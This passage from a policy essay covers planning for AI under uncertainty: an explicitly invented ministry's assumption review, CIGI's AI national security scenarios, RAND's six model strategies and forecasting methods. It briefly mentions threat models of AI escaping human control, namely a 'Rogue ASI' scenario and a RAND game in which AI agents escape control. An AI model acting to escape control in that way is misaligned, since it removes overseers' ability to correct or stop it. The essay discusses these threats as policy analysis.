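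Reviews also take up analysts' time. RAND listed 23 assumptions for Army 21. If each check takes two weeks, checking that many every quarter would take 184 weeks of work a year, or about four full-time analysts. Checking the five most urgent every quarter and the rest once a year would take 76 weeks. Mengesha warns that when money runs short, systems meant to track live indicators turn into periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

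Someone also has to check that the signposts still work. METR's first trial of AI coding tools, with data from early 2025, found that experienced programmers took about 20 per cent longer with AI. By February 2026, METR considered its next trial unreliable because so many programmers refused to work without AI (METR, 2026). A ministry that relied on these trials alone would have had no reliable measure of uplift just as it began to matter.

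The most expensive risk is stopping and restarting large programmes. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should support research, training and infrastructure steadily, because these take years to mature and lose value when funding changes with each new forecast. A ministry can limit the damage by making a programme harder to stop than to start. For example, it might begin the second site when uplift reaches 3.1 but cancel only if two successive reviews put uplift below 2, so that a single weak survey result would not halt construction.

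All of these objections are weaker if planners review each assumption at its own interval. The longest safe interval is the warning time a signpost gives, minus the time needed to decide and act. If a signpost gives 12 months' warning, the decision takes one month and the action takes four, planners can check it every seven months. If the action takes 14 months, no interval is short enough. Planners can usually review assumptions about geography or long-standing alliances only every two years.

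### The ministry's first quarterly review

The ministry and its findings are invented, but the public evidence is real. The ministry reviews its register in mid-December 2026, two weeks before the plan begins, while changes are still easy to make. The review panel has six members: the three owners of the assumptions, the finance director, an outside analyst and the deputy minister, who chairs it. She can move up to 5 per cent of the plan's budget without further approval. The panel must explain in writing any decision to leave the plan unchanged after a trigger is met, or to change it before one is met.

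| | Software projects | Laboratory biology | Attacks on data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | AI finished 4 of 20 projects, up from 2. New forecasts imply an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 | In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic training | Iran attacked commercial data centres in 2026. Someone probed the ministry's power supply in October |
| Trigger | Not met (5 of 20) | No new trial | Not met (one sign of the two needed) |
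| Verdict | Failing | Original wording no longer tenable | Uncertain |
| Decision | Hire 300 engineers instead of 600, and start training supervisors | Adopt the new wording, and start expanding the laboratories | Build the second site |
| Next check | March 2027 | March 2027, before the new wording expires in April | March 2027, or after any second sign |

The panel disagrees most about software. The chief information officer points out that AI has not reached the trigger, and that the panel agreed to decide about the contract only when it did. The outside analyst replies that 4 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 6 and 44 per cent. The assumption has to last until the end of 2028, a year longer than the new forecasts suggest it will. The chair thinks both have a point, so she neither cancels the contract nor hires everyone at once. If AI does no better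 in the March test, the ministry can hire the other 300 engineers after a three-month delay.

Training the 40 supervisors takes 18 months, so they will not be ready until June 2028, six months after AI might be able to do the work. The panel therefore also recruits ten people who already supervise AI agents at software companies. It could have avoided this expense by starting the training in July, as the ministry's own lead-time estimate had implied.

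The panel adopts the rewritten biology assumption, which expires in April 2027, and nobody argues for delaying the expansion of the laboratories. The chief scientific adviser increases the next trial from 75 to at least 105 volunteers in each group. Before the trial, she tests the tasks on a small group to check that about half the people in it can succeed without AI.

The director of strategic policy objects that Iran's attacks were only retaliation. The others accept this, but five of the six members still put the chance of an attack during the plan above 2 per cent, the level at which the second site pays for itself. The six estimates run from 1 to 15 per cent. The members do not need to agree on a number to approve the site, and the chair records the reasons:

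*The panel approves a second site, able to run essential services and AI agents, although the trigger for an attack has not been met. The site takes 12 months to build. Current forecasts imply an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, and waiting until March would delay completion until spring 2028. Five of six members put the chance of an attack above 2 per cent. The director of strategic policy dissents, and would wait for a second warning sign. The panel will reconsider before signing the main construction contract in May if the forecasts move back by more than a year or the estimated cost rises above 300 million.*

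At 300 million, the site would pay for itself only if the chance of an attack were above 3 per cent, and two of the five members who voted for it had estimated that chance at exactly 3 per cent.

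## What "a framework, not a prediction" can and cannot claim

Members of the invented ministry's panel could disagree about the odds of an attack, but they still had to judge whether those odds were above 2 per cent. Some writers on AI strategy try to avoid odds altogether by offering a framework for thinking about several futures. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that Washington needs a way to make choices under uncertainty, not "another prediction about the AI age".

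### When a plan needs no odds

The best argument for this position is that a plan that does better than another in every future has the higher expected result, whatever probabilities anyone assigns. Suppose plan A scores 60 in one future and 40 in another, while plan B scores 50 and 30. Plan A's expected score is 10 points higher whatever the odds, so officials who disagree about the future can still agree on the plan. Few plans are better in every future, but one is often better across a wide range of probabilities. The ministry choosing its forces, for example, could prefer the staged purchase unless it thought slow AI progress was more than about 70 per cent likely.

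A set of scenarios is also hard to refute. A forecaster who gives AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2027 will look wrong if it doesn't. A planner who describes one future with AGI in 2027, one with AGI in 2040 and one without it claims only that each is possible and worth preparing for. Scenario planners consider this a strength. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) value the method for improving decisions and changing how managers think, neither of which requires a correct forecast.

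Both arguments are sound, but the first applies only to advice that really is better in every future.

### Five scenarios from a workshop in Ottawa

In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a one-day workshop with the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and company representatives took part. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026).

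They combined five paths for AI's abilities up to 2030 with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 combinations. They developed five of these, favouring extreme ones because governments tend to neglect them. Three of the five involve artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at most or all mental work.

| Scenario for 2030 | What has happened | Advice specific to it |
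|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | AI is barely better than in 2026 but more reliable, and its use spreads | Remove obstacles to adoption and help workers retrain |
| Precarious Precipice | AI beats people at many computer tasks and may be one breakthrough from AGI | Prepare for extreme job losses and, if needed, agree international limits on automation |
| Hypercompetition | Several companies or states each control an ASI | Build trust between rivals and keep AI out of key military decisions |
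| Hyperpower | One company or state controls the only ASI | Stop a small faction from taking it over |
| Rogue ASI | Nobody controls it | Be able to stop anyone building ASI, and prepare emergency shutdowns |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the advice in the last column "necessary bets", because each action matters mainly in one scenario. A longer list of "no regrets" actions would probably help in several or all of the scenarios. It includes stronger cyber defences, protection for whistleblowers, and archives that would survive an internet shutdown. Governments would normally carry out the "no regrets" actions and only prepare the "necessary bets", but Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that they may need to carry out both as soon as possible.

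This advice depends on several claims about the world. None of the five scenarios has AGI lasting without leading to ASI, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota expect many copies of an AGI running in parallel to produce ASI almost at once. They also left out uncontrolled AI below the level of AGI, since control seems easier there. RAND's Robot Insurgency game, in which AI agents escape control in a world otherwise much like today's, may be such a case. Cass-Beggs and da Mota prefer preventing a rogue ASI to fighting one because they think it would probably be unstoppable. They describe the cost of acting now as relatively modest, without giving a figure. Much of the advice requires the United States and China to cooperate.

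### RAND's six model strategies

*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) compares strategies instead of futures. It reviews existing AI strategy documents and sets out six model strategies, each with a different national goal. The names and goals below come from a summary written by ChatGPT, *RAND's Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, on Pascal's Chatbot Q&As. The last column gives an assumption that would have to hold for each strategy to work.

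| Strategy | Goal | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible technology leadership | Keep the lead in AI models and chips | Rivals cannot quickly copy a breakthrough |
| Domestic diffusion | Use AI throughout the economy | Using AI widely matters more than inventing it |
| Global network predominance | Make American chips, cloud services and models the world's standard | Other countries will accept this dependence |
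| Domestic safety and alignment | Reduce catastrophic risks, partly by licensing models | American rules help even if other countries ignore them |
| Shared benefits for Americans | Improve jobs, health care and education | Government can spread the gains widely enough to win trust |
| Shared benefits for the world | Help other countries with health, development and climate | This help earns more support than China's offers |

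Mazarr and Agachi do not present any of the six as a complete strategy. They end with several "no-regret steps" as the first foundations for a strategy, and the ChatGPT summary stresses that they want it to adapt as events unfold.

Some of these assumptions conflict. The Kritik Bakış essay points out that people who put innovation first assume breakthroughs build on one another and are hard to copy. People who want to spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. A government can fund both, but it should expect one to perform worse than its supporters hope.

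The RAND paper also opens with predictions. Mazarr and Agachi write that the United States is about to enter a transformative industrial transition and that AI will help determine which countries are strong and which are weak, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts claim. They give no dates or probabilities for these predictions, so nobody can score their accuracy. But if AI turned out to matter only about as much as the smartphone, a government following any of the six strategies would probably spend too much.

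### A budget implies odds

An action that is useful in every scenario is not necessarily better than the alternatives in every scenario, and only the second property removes the need for odds. Suppose a government can afford one of two projects that cost the same. Protecting hospital computers would save 120 million in all five CIGI scenarios. An emergency shutdown system for data centres would save 20 million in four of them and 2 billion in the Rogue ASI scenario. Both are useful everywhere, but the shutdown system is the better purchase only if

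20(1 − p) + 2,000p > 120

where p is the chance of a rogue ASI. That requires p to be above about 5 per cent.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota use the same figure, arguing that governments would be irresponsible to have no plans for AGI or ASI even if it had only a 5 per cent chance of arriving within five years. This is a good argument for writing plans, which takes few resources. It does not settle the choice between the two projects, because the 5 per cent covers every kind of AGI and ASI, and the chance of a rogue one would be lower.

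They could reply that human extinction would cost far more than 2 billion. If the shutdown system saved 2 trillion, the threshold would fall to 0.005 per cent, and almost anyone worried about ASI would choose it. But the same reasoning would support spending on any other possible catastrophe of that size. Officials would still need rough odds to choose among them, and some idea of whether the shutdown would work.

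The necessary bets also compete with one another. For the AI Stall, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to speed up adoption by removing regulatory obstacles. For the Precarious Precipice, they want countries to be able to limit how much work and decision-making they automate. A government can prepare for both but not fully carry out both, so its choice will depend on how likely it thinks each scenario is and how bad each would be.

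They express their own judgements of likelihood in words, calling a stall "unlikely" and human control of an ASI "highly unlikely", at least if ASI comes soon. Such words convey less than numbers. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017), Friedman, Baker and colleagues studied 888,328 geopolitical forecasts and found that rounding them into broad verbal categories made them less accurate.

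Analysts can test a list of no-regrets actions instead of relying on discussion. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) used an economic model to examine automation policies across thousands of possible futures. The model's assumptions are debatable, but readers can at least look for the futures in which a policy does badly.

### Advice that no evidence can change

CIGI's main advice is to prepare for the full range of futures, including the most extreme. It is hard to think of a finding that would lead anyone to withdraw this advice. Faster AI progress would make it more urgent, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat a slowdown much like continued fast progress, because a breakthrough could end the slowdown at any time.

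That caution is reasonable for a year or two. But without an end date, it has the same flaw as the Ten Year Rule, because a government could keep renewing the assumption that a breakthrough may be imminent.

One workshop participant asked which objective measures and milestones governments should watch. The published recommendations include international monitoring with metrics and triggers, but they do not set a value for any trigger. A government could set one for each expensive action. For example, if it stockpiled supplies against a rogue ASI, it could agree to stop adding to them once the best AI had improved by less than a stated amount for three years in a row. The American strategies could have similar conditions. If, for a year, free models matched each new American model within a month of its release, Washington should doubt that it can hold a technological lead.

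### Imagining a future makes it seem likelier

People often read a vivid scenario as a prediction. Several newspapers, for example, mistook the year in which AI 2027 is set for its authors' median date. The authors invited some of this confusion by grading the story against real events. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list AI 2027 as an example of a scenario study.

Psychologists have found that simply imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978, *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a university football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict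 that the team would reach a major end-of-season game. Asking students to explain the imagined event as well made no further difference. Carroll interpreted the results to mean that people judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily.

Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew the events were hypothetical. A notice that a scenario is not a forecast may therefore do little to protect readers. But the effect was not universal. Students who had imagined a good season did not predict a better win-loss record, perhaps because that question made them think about individual games.

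Each of Carroll's students imagined only one outcome, whereas scenario planners use several so that no single story dominates. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, found that imagining several outcomes can cause a different error. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes exercises in which specialists and others worked through possible futures for Canada and Japan. They raised the probabilities of so many outcomes that their estimates for mutually exclusive ones added up to more than 100 per cent. Open-minded thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this error.

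A workshop can check for the problem by asking participants for probabilities before and after. Suppose a group gives three mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, then raises them to 60, 45 and 35 per cent after a day of scenarios. The new figures add up to 140 per cent. Rescaled to total 100, they become 43, 32 and 25 per cent, so the least likely outcome has still gained. The organisers should then ask whether anyone learned a fact during the day that justified the change.

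### What scenarios did to experts' investments

Better evidence about professionals comes from three field experiments reported in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). According to a later account, *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016), the workshops concerned American transport infrastructure and used four scenarios. The companies and agencies involved planned to use the results. Each participant judged whether to invest in particular projects two to six days before the workshop, so the researchers could see how working with the scenarios changed those judgements.

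The scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall, which contradicted earlier studies. Experts favoured an investment more if it proved useful in the scenario they were using, and less if it did not. This is roughly what planners hope for, because it shows that experts used the scenarios to test each investment.

Whoever chooses the scenarios can also influence which investments people support. At the Ottawa workshop, participants discussed seven versions of the five scenarios, and five of the seven included ASI by 2030. If they reacted as the transport experts did, they probably left more supportive of measures against ASI, even though the exercise gave them no new evidence that ASI was coming. Organisers have good reasons to favour extreme scenarios, but those who do should allow for this influence when they report what participants recommended.

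### The Coast Guard's repeated exercises

Experiments lasting a few days cannot show whether scenarios help an organisation over many years. Some longer-term evidence comes from the US Coast Guard, which began a scenario exercise called Long View in 1998, renamed it Evergreen in 2003, and has repeated it roughly every four years. Scoblic, in *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*, argues that officials concentrate on the short term partly because it spares them the uncertainty of the long term, so better incentives alone would not cure the habit. He found that the exercises gave Coast Guard staff a way to think about the distant future despite daily demands. Cherryflava's *How thinking long-term can improve how you manage in the short-term* reports that a former executive called the change an "inflection point". An official interviewed by the IBM Center for The Business of Government credited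 Evergreen with identifying cyber security as a strategic priority.

This qualitative study drew on the accounts of people who had worked in the service, and it did not compare the service with a similar one that lacked such exercises. RAND researchers were less favourable in 2020, concluding that the Coast Guard's strategy and planning generally lacked obvious connections to any systematic foresight work, according to CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank. Both findings may be right, since the exercises could have changed how officers thought without leaving much trace in budgets and plans.

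Chermack and colleagues describe a similar case at NASA's Johnson Space Center, based on a study led by a NASA insider of more than 30 years. In 2006 the centre's leaders rejected scenarios that gave private companies a larger role, because many of the leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. They wrote their own, in which the centre's traditional work continued. The idea of working with companies spread anyway and contributed to later partnerships. The results were less encouraging at 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios. Most gave few details about their assumptions or how the scenarios had affected decisions, and many seemed to treat the work as a formality.

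These cases suggest that scenarios mainly help people who take part in the exercise and argue about the results. Most readers of a published framework did neither. The Privy Council Office co-hosted the CIGI workshop, but Canada's national AI strategy of June 2026, 15 months later, did not discuss security at all, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis' *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*. More than 30 members of Parliament and senators have, however, called superintelligence a national security priority, according to a contributor to the same forum (Network for Strategic Analysis, 2026).

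### When a framework goes out of date

A framework can also stop being useful because events rule out its scenarios. One of CIGI's tables defines the AI Stall as AI in 2030 being similar to AI in 2025, while the full description compares it with AI in 2026. Models improved so much during 2026 that the first version is already impossible unless AI gets worse.

The Precarious Precipice scenario is also becoming dated. By 2030 it has AI completing coding and engineering tasks that take an expert several hours or days, but Claude Opus 4.6 could already complete many software tasks of that length in February 2026. A planner can therefore no longer use AI's coding ability to tell whether this scenario is emerging. The scenario also has millions of humanoid robots at work, which is still far off, so a planner could still use the number of robots as a sign.

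This makes the framework less useful for testing plans but doesn't refute it, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota never said that these things would not happen sooner. They offered the framework as a starting point for more detailed work, so its users should set a date for replacing the scenarios, as the invented ministry did for its assumption about biology.

### Attaching forecasts to a scenario

Scoblic and Tetlock (2020), in *A Better Crystal Ball*, propose a way to make scenarios easier to check. Planners keep their broad stories about the distant future and give each one a cluster of short-term questions that forecasters can answer with probabilities. Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who can see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, while "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

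Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. For the most successful, "Triumphant China", they suggest asking whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its global television network would overtake Voice of America among African audiences. The answer to the first two was no. But even a very successful China would probably have missed 10 per cent growth, so missing it is weak evidence about 2050. The answer to the third question depends on Voice of America as well as on China. In March 2025 the American government put nearly all of Voice of America's staff on leave, so the Chinese network could have overtaken it without gaining any viewers.

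A government using the CIGI framework could ask these three questions about the Precarious Precipice:

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Will METR publish an estimate in 2027 that AI progress at any company has been at least three times as fast as before October 2025 for six months or more? | The obstacles that hold AI below AGI may be giving way. Test emergency shutdowns and open talks on limiting ASI | Keep the shutdown measures at the planning stage |
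| On 30 June 2027, will any freely downloadable model score at least as high on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index as the best model of any kind did on 31 December 2026? | Advanced AI is spreading quickly, as in the scenario. Move money from restricting access to defending against misuse | Restrictions still buy time, so keep them |
| Will the first published US unemployment rate for graduates aged 25 and over be 5 per cent or more for December 2027? | Prepare emergency income support | Fund retraining trials and ask again in a year |

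If METR publishes no such estimate in 2027, which is possible, the government should discard the first question rather than count it as a no. The third question could also mislead, since an ordinary recession might raise graduate unemployment. Officials should check whether the jobs most exposed to AI were hit hardest before they blame AI.

Suppose officials give the Precarious Precipice a 50 per cent chance. They expect a yes to the second question with 80 per cent probability if that scenario is emerging and 40 per cent if it is not. A yes then raises the chance of the scenario to 67 per cent:

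(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

A no lowers the scenario's probability to 25 per cent. If officials had expected a yes with 80 per cent probability whether or not the scenario was coming true, they would learn nothing about the scenario from the answer. They should therefore write down both conditional probabilities before they use a question. Nobody can score those two figures directly, so the link between the short-term answer and the distant future remains a matter of judgement.

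Officials can act before the answer is known. If skilled forecasters raise the chance of a yes from 30 to 60 per cent in March, the government has three months' extra warning. Scoblic and Tetlock consider this the main advantage over traditional warning signs, which analysts can use only after an event. They also warn that even the best forecasters do little better than guessing about events three to five years away, which is why the questions have to be short-term. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey predicted test scores more accurately than revenue or public concern, so officials should probably trust early forecasts about downloadable models more than those about graduate unemployment.
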